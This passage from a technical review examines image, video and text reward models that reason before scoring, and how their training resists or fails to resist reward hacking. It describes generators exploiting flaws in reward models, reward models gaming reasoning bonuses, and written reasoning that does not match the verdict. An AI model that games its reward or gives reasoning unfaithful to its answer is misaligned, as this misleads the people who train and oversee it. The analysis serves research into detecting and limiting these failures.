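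$$\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,P_\theta(z\mid x)\big)$$

where $q$ is the teacher, which knows the vote, and $P_\theta$ is the student, which doesn't. The first term is high when critiques lead to the right vote, and the filter selects for this. The second term is small when the student writes much the same critiques without the vote as the teacher writes with it, and the student's training aims for this.

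The filter is weaker in practice than in the formula, where the first term depends on the images as well as the critique. The prompt used for the check contains only the user's request and the critique. If the teacher writes that a hand in the losing image has six fingers when it has five, the critique still leads to the right winner, so it passes. The filter removes invented details only when they make the critique favour the wrong image, or neither image. The student can therefore learn to write convincing reasons that aren't true of the picture.

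The method produces a fairly accurate reward model. On the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, a test of preference judgements, RationalRewards matched human preferences 64.2% of the time. Its teacher, four times as large, reached 64.1%. A student that learned from the teacher directly, without the votes as hints, reached 57.4%.

### RationalRewards as a training reward

Wang and colleagues then trained generators with DiffusionNFT, the method Ban and colleagues used. They compared RationalRewards with MultiReward, a scalar reward from earlier work on DiffusionNFT, and with the untrained Qwen3-VL-32B, which can also write a critique before scoring. The table gives results for the generator Qwen-Image on UniGenBench++, a benchmark of how well images follow their prompts.

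| Training reward | Overall, as published | Average of the ten categories | Style | Text in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen-Image) | 78.4 | 78.4 | 94.7 | 72.1 |
| MultiReward | 75.6 | 75.6 | 83.8 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.2 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 75.7 |
| RationalRewards | 82.6 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 79.8 |

For the original generator, the published overall score equals the plain average of the ten category scores. For the RationalRewards run, it is 1.5 points higher than that average, and it isn't clear why. The gap is 2.4 points for FLUX.1-dev and 4.8 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. RationalRewards still comes out ahead on the plain averages, but by less than the published totals suggest. Training on it raised FLUX.1-dev from 61.0 to 67.9 and Stable Diffusion from 60.7 to 65.8, while training on MultiReward slightly lowered both.

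The evidence about hacking consists mostly of sample images and training curves. In the MultiReward run on Qwen-Image, the reward kept rising while the pictures visibly got worse. In the RationalRewards run, the pictures kept their quality, and the reward on held-out prompts rose together with the benchmark score. Wang and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators. The length of the runs is also uncertain. The paper gives the compute per generator as about 16 GPU-hours in one place and 384 in another, which would mean either an hour or a day on their 16 GPUs.

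These runs don't show that the written reasoning caused the difference, because RationalRewards and MultiReward also differ in their underlying models and training data. A cleaner comparison would train the same 8B model on the same votes to score without writing a critique. The benchmark may also favour RationalRewards, since faithfulness to the prompt is one of the aspects RationalRewards scores directly.

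The spread of the rewards doesn't show whether a reward model resists exploitation either, because it can shrink for good or bad reasons. Wang and colleagues present RationalRewards' shrinking spread as smooth convergence, but they take MultiReward's low spread as a sign that it couldn't tell good images apart.

The generator also never receives the critique during this training. It receives only the average of the aspect scores, so a gain on one aspect can offset a loss on another. Suppose an image scores 3.2 for faithfulness and 3.2 for visual quality. If an update makes it glossier and adds an unrequested ornament, the scores might change to 3.0 and 3.8, which raises the reward from 3.2 to 3.4. A similar trade-off may have affected Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its score for text in the image fell from 15.2 to 10.1 under RationalRewards, even though text rendering is one of the aspects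 in the reward. Under MultiReward, the score rose from 15.2 to 21.8.

RationalRewards may also have learned biases from the preference votes it was trained on. About half or more of its text-to-image preferences could come from HPDv3, the dataset used to train HPSv3 and DiNa-LRM, and generators exploited both models by adding people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that RationalRewards may favour certain styles and demographics, but they haven't audited it for this.

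RationalRewards can also pass its critique to the generator by assessing a finished image and rewriting the prompt for another attempt. On the image-editing benchmark ImgEdit-Bench, this raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 3.52 to 4.01, compared with 3.84 after reinforcement learning. The generator's weights don't change and there is at most one retry, so exploits have little opportunity to build up.

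### A checklist for each image

RationalRewards applies the same few aspects to every image. The Thinking Reward Model, from Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, first decides what to check. It works in four steps:

1. It reads the prompt, looks at the image and writes a list of specific criteria, such as whether there are exactly three cups.
2. It answers yes or no for each criterion.
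3. It summarises the answers under prompt alignment, visual quality and aesthetics. For edited images, consistency with the source image takes the place of aesthetics.
4. It gives a single score.

The model starts from Qwen3.5-9B and learns this procedure from about 20,000 generated images and 28,000 edits. A teacher model wrote the criteria and judgements for these examples, and human experts reviewed and corrected them. A second training stage uses PD-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning objective, on about 4,000 pairs of images to sharpen the scores.

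A checklist like this can include specific flaws that a fixed set of aspects would cover only vaguely. But its criteria depend on the image as well as the prompt, so two images in the same training group can be scored against different checklists. For a prompt that asks for a bicycle, the list might include straight spokes if the wheels are in full view, but not if a hedge hides them. A generator could therefore earn a higher score by learning to hide the parts it draws badly. This could happen even if the reward is well designed, since it makes sense to check only what is visible. The exploit is hypothetical, and Bai and colleagues do not report observing it in their results.

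The table covers three generators trained on the reward model's scores with Flow-GRPO. Each cell shows the benchmark score before and after training. All three benchmarks mainly test how well a generator follows the prompt. TIIF has two columns because its instructions come in short and long versions.

| Generator | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.86 → 0.89 | 85.1 → 86.6 | 74.9 → 80.7 | 75.6 → 81.4 |
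| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 → 0.73 | 83.8 → 85.3 | 70.8 → 77.6 | 74.8 → 81.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.66 → 0.72 | 84.2 → 86.2 | 72.9 → 78.0 | 72.8 → 76.2 |

The FLUX.1-dev result is encouraging because training on HPS-type rewards had lowered the model's GenEval score. But RewardDance had produced a slightly larger gain with a reward model that wrote nothing before scoring, which shows that a generator can avoid the drop without a reward model that reasons first. The training setups differ, so the comparison doesn't show that RewardDance is better.

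Bai and colleagues also compared their Thinking Reward Model with EditScore-72B, an editing reward model eight times its size, under identical training settings. After 300 steps, the spread of rewards within a group had fallen by 14.9% with the Thinking Reward Model and by 50.5% with EditScore. The trained generators scored almost the same on ImgEdit-Bench, at 4.52 and 4.51, so the wider spread evidently didn't produce a better generator there. EditScore also generates its assessment as text, so the comparison doesn't test reasoning against a plain score.

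The benchmark tables cover only finished generators, so they can't show whether quality peaked earlier in training or whether the images drifted in style while still containing the right objects.

### Keeping the benefit without the cost

Writing a critique for every training image takes a lot of compute. In the RationalRewards experiments, half of the 16 GPUs ran only the reward model. When a reward model gives its score as text, reinforcement learning also assigns a single shared reward to the reasoning and the score, so if the result is wrong, the training signal doesn't show which of the two caused the error.

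*Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DeScore, a video reward model that separates reasoning from scoring. The model writes its reasoning and then adds a special token, and a scoring head turns the features at that token into the reward. The head can learn from votes through the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss while reinforcement learning improves the reasoning. In the first stage of training, DeScore randomly hides the reasoning from the head so that the head learns to use the video as well as the text.

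The DeScore experiments compared several versions, all built on Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows how often each agreed with human choices on the team's own test set and on VideoGen-Bench, which contains videos from other sources.

| Version | Own test set | VideoGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| First stage: head without reasoning | 58.8% | 58.9% |
| First stage: head with reasoning | 61.5% | 65.4% |
| First stage: reasoning hidden at random | 65.6% | 67.2% |
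| Second stage: reinforcement learning on the reasoning only | 69.1% | 64.8% |
| Second stage: reinforcement learning and Bradley-Terry loss | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| Alternative: reasoning and score both written as text | 68.3% | 71.2% |

Reasoning clearly improved accuracy here. Hiding the reasoning at random improved it further, and on the team's own test set this second gain was larger than the first. One example in the paper shows DeScore giving an accurate score after imperfect reasoning, which its developers count as an advantage. It is an advantage, but it is hard to reconcile with the RationalRewards argument, because if a score can be right when the critique is wrong, the critique isn't tightly constraining the score.

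Training only the reasoning in the second stage raised accuracy on the team's own test set but lowered it from 67.2% to 64.8% on VideoGen-Bench. The developers suggest that the reasoning improved but the scoring head did not adapt to the change.

The researchers then used DeScore to train Wan-2.1-1.3B, a small video generator. With one training method, its VBench scores rose from 0.547 to 0.645 for aesthetic quality and from 0.527 to 0.541 for motion. The generator therefore didn't start producing motionless clips, a known exploit of video rewards. These figures only compare the generator before and after training. They include no run with another reward model, and they don't test long optimisation.

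DeScore still has to write its reasoning at each use. Joint Reward Modeling, or JRM, drops that step. Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model for image editing on two tasks at once. A scoring head learned to rank images from votes, and a language output learned to reproduce 200,000 critiques written by GPT-5. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.7$$

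Only the head runs when the model is used, so any benefit from the critiques must come from their effect on the features that the head shares with the language output.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by training other versions on neutral captions, on critiques shuffled so they were paired with the wrong images, and on no text. They then used most of these versions to train the generator OmniGen2 with Flow-GRPO. The last two columns show the generator's gains on two editing benchmarks.

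| Text learned alongside the votes | Accuracy on EditReward-Bench | Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Gain on GEdit-Bench | Gain on ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% | +0.82 | +0.23 |
| Captions | 82.3% | 67.1% | +0.89 | +0.32 |
| Shuffled critiques | 68.3% | 59.2% | +0.49 | +0.15 |
| Critiques written without the assigned score | 84.0% | 68.2% | – | – |
| Critiques written with the assigned score | 85.1% | 69.3% | +1.00 | +0.50 |

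Shuffling the critiques clearly hurt performance, so the benefit doesn't come only from training on more text. But captions produced about half of the improvement on EditReward-Bench, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from describing the images rather than judging them.

This result is better controlled than the RationalRewards comparison because the votes and the architecture stay the same. It also weakens the argument that a score is safer because it has to follow a critique. JRM's score follows no critique, yet the generator trained with it improved more than the one trained with a votes-only reward model. Yang and colleagues report that the reward rose steadily and tracked GEdit-Bench during training. That is encouraging for a run of that length, but it doesn't show how much longer training could continue before the generator exploited the reward.

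Z-Reward is a related design that distils reasoning into a distribution over scores.

### A warning from short stories

More accurate judges don't always train better models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies this with language models that write short stories. Over hundreds of training steps, it compares judges that reason with judges that don't.

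Raychev and colleagues began with pairs of stories from Reddit and used the votes to determine which story readers preferred. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict these preferences, and it matched 79% of them on held-out pairs. They then froze this model and used it as the gold measure. Smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned from the gold model's choices. "Answer-only" judges output just A or B and learned by imitating the correct answer. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before answering and learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct answer.

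Each judge then trained a story-writing model. The writer produced two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to the rejected one. Training lasted about 460 steps. Every ten steps, the writer produced stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the gold model's comparisons of these stories gave the writer an Elo rating. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

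On the fixed set of human-written stories, the thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But the writers they trained usually did worse than those trained by answer-only judges. The table shows how far ahead the writers trained by answer-only judges were, with 95% intervals. One column uses each writer's highest rating, and the other uses the average of its five highest.

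| Writer size | Judge size | Lead at the peak | Lead over the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 25 (−18 to 88) |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 193 (134 to 257) |
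| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 243 (189 to 343) |

Answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval excludes zero. In the eighth, which used the smallest writer, the thinking judge had a slight lead that could easily be due to chance. The intervals reflect uncertainty in the comparisons between stories but not the variation from repeating the training, and each setting has only one run per type of judge.

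The runs with thinking judges also declined more after their peak, by 130 points on average compared with 60. In one run with a 4B writer and a 4B thinking judge, the writer's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two scales aren't comparable, but the opposite trends are the pattern expected from over-optimisation, which reasoning before the verdict didn't prevent in this run.

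Raychev and colleagues don't conclude that the reasoning is to blame, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and either difference could explain the result. Reinforcement learning rewarded the thinking judges only for the final answer. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that these judges may have learned reasoning that works on human stories and fails on the writer's increasingly unusual ones.

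The gold model's scores may also be biased, because it is an answer-only judge from the same family of models. Answer-only judges may share more of its quirks, which would make their writers look better than they are. A different, larger model from that family compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the answer-only writer's story in 42 (52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%), so this check neither confirms nor rules out the answer-only writer's advantage.

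A high gold rating didn't always mean varied writing. With a 4B writer and a 4B judge, 94% of the answer-only writer's stories began with the same line when its gold rating peaked. Human readers might well have objected, as evaluators did when image generators lost their variety, but no people rated these stories.

The result may not carry over to images. Stories have no equivalent of visual defects such as warped hands, and the thinking judges were trained differently from RationalRewards, which imitates critiques that a teacher wrote after seeing the vote. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that a judge that reasons can agree better with the gold measure on a fixed test yet work worse as a reward.

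### What does a written critique constrain?

The claim that a score is hard to inflate when the reward model must justify it overlooks who is doing the inflating. The reward model is frozen and gains nothing from a high score. The generator does the exploiting, and it doesn't have to justify anything. If $z$ is a critique that the reward model might write about image $x$, and $s(x,z)$ is the score that follows, the expected reward is

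$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_\theta(z\mid x)}\big[s(x,z)\big]$$

Training changes the generator so that its images raise $R$, which rewards both better pictures and pictures that the reward model tends to describe favourably. If the reward model tends to describe glossy pictures as "rich in detail", gloss raises the reward just as it would with a scoring head, except that the model also writes a favourable explanation for each inflated score.

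Reasoning helps to the extent that it makes the reward model's errors rarer or less consistent. A reward model asked to assess physical quality can account for a bent racket handle that a general preference model would have missed, which helps protect against the listed flaws. Hong and colleagues' artifact detector provides much of the same protection without written reasoning, so what the model checks for may matter more than whether it writes out the answer.

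A critique can't add information that the reward model never extracted from the image. If the model doesn't detect that the racket's handle is bent, it will write that the racket looks realistic, in a sentence as fluent as a correct one. Averaging scores from several sampled critiques would reduce the effect of random variation in wording, but it wouldn't remove a mistake that appears in nearly all of them. The generator can still learn to exploit that mistake during training.

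Some of the apparent resistance could also come from the training method. Generators trained on written critiques normally learn through methods such as Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, which don't use the reward model's gradient and would protect an ordinary scoring head in the same way. This can't explain RationalRewards' advantage over MultiReward, since both runs used DiffusionNFT, but it matters when comparing a reasoning model with older results from ReFL or DRaFT, which do use the gradient.

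### More accurate is not the same as harder to exploit

The evidence that reasoning improves preference accuracy is fairly strong. Reasoning helped DeScore when the underlying model and votes were kept the same, and learning critiques helped JRM even though it does not write them when scoring. But the size of the advantage varies between tests. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, the Thinking Reward Model scored 67.9% on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, while HPSv3, which has a scoring head, scored 60.2%. On GenAI-Bench their scores were nearly the same, at 71.2% and 70.8%, and HPSv3 was slightly ahead of RationalRewards. For models that score one image at a time, these figures exclude pairs the model scored as ties, which inflates the accuracy of any model that ties often.

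Accuracy predicted the generator's gains in the JRM experiments, where the four versions used for generator training ranked in the same order on accuracy as their generators did on both editing benchmarks. In the story experiments, accuracy often predicted the wrong order, even among thinking judges of the same size. One 4B judge agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time at step 250 of its training and 82.3% at step 300, but the step-250 version trained the better writer.

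These findings don't necessarily conflict. The JRM versions differed by up to 17 points in accuracy, and Yang and colleagues measured how much a generator had gained by the end of training. A reward model that often misranks ordinary images will guide a generator poorly from the start. Once several reward models are good enough to guide early improvement, they differ more in how they score the unusual images that appear later, and a fixed test contains few of those. A developer choosing between two accurate reasoning models would therefore learn more from training a small generator on each, well past the point where quality first levels off, than from a one-point difference in test accuracy.

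## What does a cap on the reward for reasoning achieve?

A reward model can write out its reasoning and still pick its answer some other way. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about two images and then choose the better one. The model earned reward for using the right format and for choosing the image that people had chosen. On pairs where people largely agreed, it was right 72% of the time. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking", it was right 73% of the time, so the reasoning apparently contributed nothing. Another language model judged that 10.1% of the answers contradicted the reasoning before them.

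Rewarding only correct verdicts does little to prevent this, because a correct verdict earns the same reward whatever reasoning precedes it. Developers therefore add a bonus for reasoning, but the model can learn to exploit that bonus too.

### When the bonus outweighs the verdict

If a correct verdict earns 1 and each reasoning step earns 0.1, a wrong verdict after 12 steps earns 1.2 and a correct verdict after one step earns 1.1, so training favours the long, wrong response. If the total bonus for reasoning is capped at 0.3, the wrong verdict earns only 0.3, while the correct one still earns 1.1. With any cap below 1, every correct verdict earns more than every wrong one.

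A cap does less when the verdicts in a group are all correct, because group-relative training then compares the responses only by their bonus. Suppose four correct responses have one, two, three and four steps. Without a cap, the longest gets the largest advantage, and cutting the bonus to 0.01 per step doesn't change the advantages, since GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. With a cap of 0.3, the responses with three and four steps tie. Once every response has at least three steps, all the advantages are zero and adding steps doesn't increase the reward.

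A cap on the reward for reasoning can stop a model from padding its reasoning, where a smaller reward per step would not. But it doesn't improve the reasoning, and three empty sentences would still earn the full bonus.

### Paying for a better answer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VR-Thinker*, reward reasoning for what it changes instead of how long it is. VR-Thinker is a 7-billion-parameter reward model that compares two videos. It starts with four frames from each video and gives a provisional answer. It can then request other frames, reason about them and revise the answer before giving a final one. In each answer, the model chooses one video or a tie separately for prompt match, visual quality, motion and overall preference.

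The accuracy reward gives half its weight to the overall preference and half to the three separate aspects:

$$r_{\text{acc}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}(\text{overall preference correct}) + \tfrac12\cdot\frac{\text{number of aspects correct}}{3}$$

The aspects are meant to make lucky guesses rarer. If a model picks from $N$ possible answers, is right with probability $p$, and guesses uniformly whenever it misses the key evidence, the share of responses that are right by luck is $(1-p)/(N-1)$. With $p = 0.7$, that is 15% for three answers and 0.375% for 81, the number of combinations of four three-way judgements. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the four judgements aren't independent. A video that looks better is usually also preferred overall. A lucky overall preference also still earns half the reward, even if every aspect is wrong.

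The reasoning bonus, which Wang and colleagues call the CoT gain reward (for "chain of thought"), adds up the improvements in accuracy from one answer to the next:

$$r_{\text{cot}} = k\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\big(r_{\text{acc}}^{\,i+1}-r_{\text{acc}}^{\,i}\big) = k\,\big(r_{\text{acc}}^{\,t}-r_{\text{acc}}^{\,1}\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}^{\,i}$ is the accuracy reward that the $i$-th answer would receive, $t$ is the number of answers, and $k$ is 0.2. The rewards for the middle answers cancel out, leaving only the difference between the last and the first. Twelve rounds of reasoning therefore bring no more reward than two. Wang and colleagues don't set a separate upper limit, but accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the bonus can't exceed 0.2. It can fall as low as −0.2 if the reasoning turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

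They chose a small $k$ to avoid reward hacking. In a search over several values, 0.2 gave the best accuracy and larger values brought no further gain. Their likely explanation is that the model learned to stay neutral in its early answers so that it could collect a larger improvement later. The formula shows why that pays. Accuracy and bonus together come to

$$(1+k)\,r_{\text{acc}}^{\,t} - k\,r_{\text{acc}}^{\,1}$$

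so a good first answer counts against the model. With $k=0.2$, a response that is right from the start earns 1.0. One that first calls everything a tie and then gets everything right earns 1.2, provided that none of the correct judgements was a tie.

This incentive exists for any positive $k$, but the bonus can rank a less accurate final answer above a more accurate one only when $k$ exceeds 0.2. The smallest possible difference in final accuracy is one aspect, worth 1/6. A response that starts with nothing right and ends with one aspect wrong earns $\tfrac56(1+k)$, which is exactly 1.0 when $k$ is 0.2. At $k=0.5$ it earns 1.25, more than a response that was right throughout. Wang and colleagues found the 0.2 value by trial and don't mention this threshold, so the match may be a coincidence.

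Removing the bonus altogether clearly lowered accuracy, and by more than removing the exploratory reward described below. But the experiments didn't include a comparison between capped and uncapped versions of the bonus. Changing $k$ changes both the bonus for each improvement and the maximum bonus, so the search over $k$ can't separate their effects. The results support rewarding improvement moderately, but they don't show how much the cap contributes.

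### A bonus that switches off

VR-Thinker also has an exploratory reward, which comes closer to an explicit cap. Asking for more frames is risky early in training because a badly formed request can lose reward, so the model may settle for reasoning about the frames it already has. Wang and colleagues considered a bonus that would grow with the share of responses that request frames, but expected the model to exploit it by making useless requests. They instead pay the bonus only while that share is below 20%:

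$$r_{\text{explo}} = \max(0.2 - \text{share},\,0)\quad\text{for responses that request frames}$$

The model writes eight responses per query, so the share that request frames is 12.5% if one does and 25% if two do. The bonus therefore applies only when exactly one of the eight requests frames. Because this reward has a weight of 0.5, the bonus adds 0.0375 to the total reward.

VR-Thinker still made some unnecessary requests for more frames. In one example, the prompt describes a girl walking forward, the first video shows her and the second shows an empty street. VR-Thinker immediately rates the first video higher but scores the motion as a tie and requests more frames to check whether the girl appears elsewhere in the second video. She doesn't, and the final answer also rates the first video higher for motion. If that answer is correct, the response received a gain bonus of about 0.03 for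 a round of reasoning that made little difference. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to excessive caution, though one example can't show whether the bonus encouraged it. They report that the extra rounds rarely harm accuracy.

The extra rounds take time, which adds up when a generator needs thousands of scores. With eight input frames on a single A800 GPU, VR-Thinker had a latency of 7.55 seconds, compared with 0.93 for UnifiedReward, which doesn't reason at length. But VR-Thinker chose the video that people preferred in 82.3% of the untied pairs on GenAI-Bench, compared with 76.8% for UnifiedReward. UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons in text without requesting frames, reached 80.4% and took 5.40 seconds.

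### Does the reasoning convince a second model?

The reward in Gambashidze and colleagues' method depends on whether the reasoning supports the verdict. A second vision-language model, the listener, stays frozen during training. It reads the prompt, the images and the reasoning without the final answer, and gives a probability $p$ that the image people preferred is the better one. The total reward is

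$$r = r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,\mathbb{1}(\text{verdict correct}) + 0.5\,\max(0,\,p-0.5)$$

The listener's part is worth at most 0.25 and a correct verdict is worth 0.5, so even at its maximum the listener's part can't lift a wrong verdict above a correct one in the same format. When $p$ is below 0.5, the listener's part is zero, so reasoning that points firmly to the wrong image scores the same on this part as reasoning that leaves the listener undecided.

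Gambashidze and colleagues trained on a random 16% of the HPDv2 pairs, whose images come from older generators, and tested on newer images from generators such as FLUX and Midjourney. The table covers the 5,139 pairs with the clearest majorities, each with at least 20 votes. The accuracies have a margin of error of ±1.2 points.

| Training | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning replaced | Answers that contradict the reasoning |
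|---|---|---|---|
| Without listener | 72% | 73% | 10.1% |
| With listener | 76% | 70% | 8.3% |

The middle column shows that after training with the listener, removing the reasoning lowered accuracy by six points, so the verdict had come to depend on it. But the contradictions fell only slightly, and on the older ImageReward test set the listener raised accuracy by just 0.2 points, from 67.2% to 67.4%.

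Gambashidze and colleagues also found that the reasoner was less accurate the more its scores differed from the listener's. They treat this disagreement as a sign of faulty reasoning. Some of it may instead reflect difficult pairs, on which two models would be more likely to disagree and to be wrong.

The listener can reward reasoning that leads to the right choice but isn't true, as can the filter on RationalRewards' critiques. For example, a reasoner could raise $p$ just by stating firmly that the first image is better. The listener receives the images, which the filter doesn't, but it appears to be the same model that the reasoner started from, so it may miss the same things. The limit on the listener's part of the reward stops persuasive writing from outweighing the verdict. However, among responses that choose correctly, the most persuasive one still gets the largest advantage. The experiments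 tested only one weight for the listener, so they don't show whether a lower or higher limit would work better.

### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

A developer can also protect the verdict without a cap, by withholding the bonus from wrong answers. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, used this rule to train language models on mathematics problems. Their bonus is for short reasoning, because models trained to reason often write far more than an easy problem needs. The reward is

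$$r = V\,(1+\lambda\delta) - \alpha$$

where $V$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\delta$ sets the size of the bonus. The term $\alpha$ is roughly 0.9 times the share of attempts at that problem that the original model got right, so it is high for easy problems. A direct answer has $\lambda = 1$ and keeps the whole bonus. For an answer with reasoning,

$$\lambda = e^{-\alpha T/\tau}$$

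where $T$ is the response's length in tokens and $\tau$ is the original model's average length on the same problem. On a problem that the original model always solves, a response of average length keeps 41% of the bonus. On one that it solves a tenth of the time, the same relative length keeps 91%.

A wrong answer earns $-\alpha$ whatever its length, and a correct one earns at least $1-\alpha$, so no value of $\delta$ can make a wrong answer earn more. In the earlier example, the wrong verdict with 12 steps would earn nothing under this rule. But a correct verdict with 12 steps would earn 2.2, so a bonus for longer reasoning would still need a cap to prevent padding.

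The reward did make a small model more efficient. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate within three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, while its responses got 28% shorter. Validation accuracy was substantially worse without the length-dependent factor $\lambda$, particularly on that competition. However, DeepScaleR-Preview, a standard reasoning model trained on the same problems, solved 58% with even fewer tokens, so much of the improvement may come from ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics.

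The rule would also protect a preference model less well than it protects a mathematics model, because poor reasoning can still receive the bonus when the model guesses correctly. A guess between two images is right about half the time, while a guess at a competition problem is almost always wrong.

### Limiting the gap between two scores

The Thinking Reward Model writes a checklist before it scores an image, and its only separate reward for reasoning is a small one of 0.1 for a valid format. In training, it could still get a higher reward by exaggerating the difference between two images, so Bai and colleagues designed PD-GRPO (pairwise dual-group relative policy optimisation) to prevent that.

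For each pair of images, the model writes eight assessments of the preferred image and eight of the other, and scores each image on its own. Bai and colleagues wanted to keep this separate scoring partly because judges that compare two images can be sensitive to their order. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, for example, the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B model gave inconsistent verdicts on 54.7% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the images.

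They first tried a reward based on the Bradley-Terry formula. An assessment that gives the preferred image a score of $s^+$ earns

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{s^+-s^--m}{\tau}\right)$$

averaged over the eight scores $s^-$ of the other image. The constant $m$ is a margin and $\tau$ here is a temperature that controls how quickly the reward rises. The reward always increases with the gap, even when the model has already ranked the images correctly. On a bounded scale, this pushes the preferred image towards the top and the other towards the bottom, which Bai and colleagues call score polarisation.

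PD-GRPO gives a fixed reward instead. An assessment of the preferred image receives a reward of 1 if its score exceeds the other image's average by more than a margin $m$, and 0 otherwise. An assessment of the other image receives 1 if its score is more than $m$ below the preferred image's average. The margin is 0.05 for image generation and 0 for editing, with scores rescaled before the comparison.

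If the other image scores 0.60 every time, assessments that give the preferred image 0.68 and 0.95 both receive a reward of 1 under PD-GRPO's rule. Under the Bradley-Terry reward with no margin and a temperature of 0.1, they would receive 0.69 and 0.97, so training would favour the more extreme score. When all 16 assessments satisfy PD-GRPO's rule, their advantages are zero and the pair no longer drives the scores apart. Until then, some pressure to widen the gap remains, because scores vary between assessments and a wider gap makes it less likely that any of them falls short of the margin.

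Bai and colleagues show polarisation with a plot comparing the score distributions under the two rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry reward, scores for preferred images kept rising and scores for the others kept falling. Bai and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry version. The second stage of training, which used PD-GRPO, raised accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 65.8% to 67.9% for generated images and from 53.0% to 58.2% for edited ones. If ties count as half right, the gain for generated images shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.1. The second stage helped, but a Bradley-Terry reward might have improved accuracy as much.

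Polarised scores wouldn't necessarily harm a generator's training, because group-relative training cancels a uniform stretching of the scores. The harm would come from scores bunching at the ends of the scale. If a polarised model gives nearly every decent image the maximum score, the generator can't learn from those scores which image is better, and one image with a low score would dominate the group.

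### How much of this reaches the generator?

The gain bonus, listener and margin are limits that apply only while the reward model is being trained, so the generator's own reward does not include them. A cap can therefore protect the generator only indirectly, by making the reward model's scores harder to exploit.

A model that has learned to look for evidence may detect flaws that other models miss. But if a generator's unusual images led the listener-trained model to write poor assessments, its verdicts could suffer more than those of a model that ignores its own reasoning, because they might depend more on those assessments.

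None of these experiments tests the effect on a generator. Wang and colleagues and Gambashidze and colleagues evaluated their reward models only on fixed sets of videos or images. The newer images in the listener experiment differ from the training data, but they did not come from a generator optimised against that reward model. Bai and colleagues trained several generators, but always with the PD-GRPO version, so there is no Bradley-Terry run for comparison.

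The closest evidence is the benchmark gain Lian and colleagues' video generator made with the win-tie loss, which also limits score gaps. Their reward models didn't reason before scoring, so the result supports limiting score gaps more than capping a reasoning bonus.

A direct test would train several reward models from one checkpoint, with the same votes and the same bonus per reasoning step, changing only the cap. It would then train a copy of the same generator against each frozen reward model until people began to rate that copy's images lower. Comparing when the decline began would show whether the cap had helped.

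A developer could also place the limit inside the generator's reward. Let $s_0$ be a score that the reward model gives without reasoning and $s_z$ the score that it gives after reasoning. The reward could be

$$R = s_0 + \mathrm{clip}(s_z - s_0,\,-c,\,c)$$

where the clip keeps the change between $-c$ and $c$. With $s_0 = 0.6$ and $c = 0.1$, an assessment that praises a glossy surface and asks for 0.9 could raise the reward only to 0.7. Unfortunately, an assessment that notices a missing hand and asks for 0.2 could lower it only to 0.5. Using $\min(s_z,\,s_0+c)$ instead would let reasoning lower the reward freely while still limiting how far it could raise it. That would preserve the warning about the hand, but any image that the unreasoned score overrates would still be open to exploitation whenever the written assessment missed the same flaw.

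## How do conservative objectives use several reward models?

A generator can exploit an error in its reward model for as long as training lasts. A second reward model may not make the same error, so developers sometimes train several and combine their scores. Researchers call this a reward-model ensemble. Conservative objectives lower the reward for outputs on which the models disagree.

The reward models in an ensemble must all estimate the same thing for their disagreement to indicate uncertainty. If HPS scores an image highly but an object detector can't find the requested dog in it, the scores differ because they measure different qualities, and both may be reliable.

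### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining scores. Write $R_i(x)$ for the score that member $i$ gives to output $x$, and $k$ for the number of members. Then

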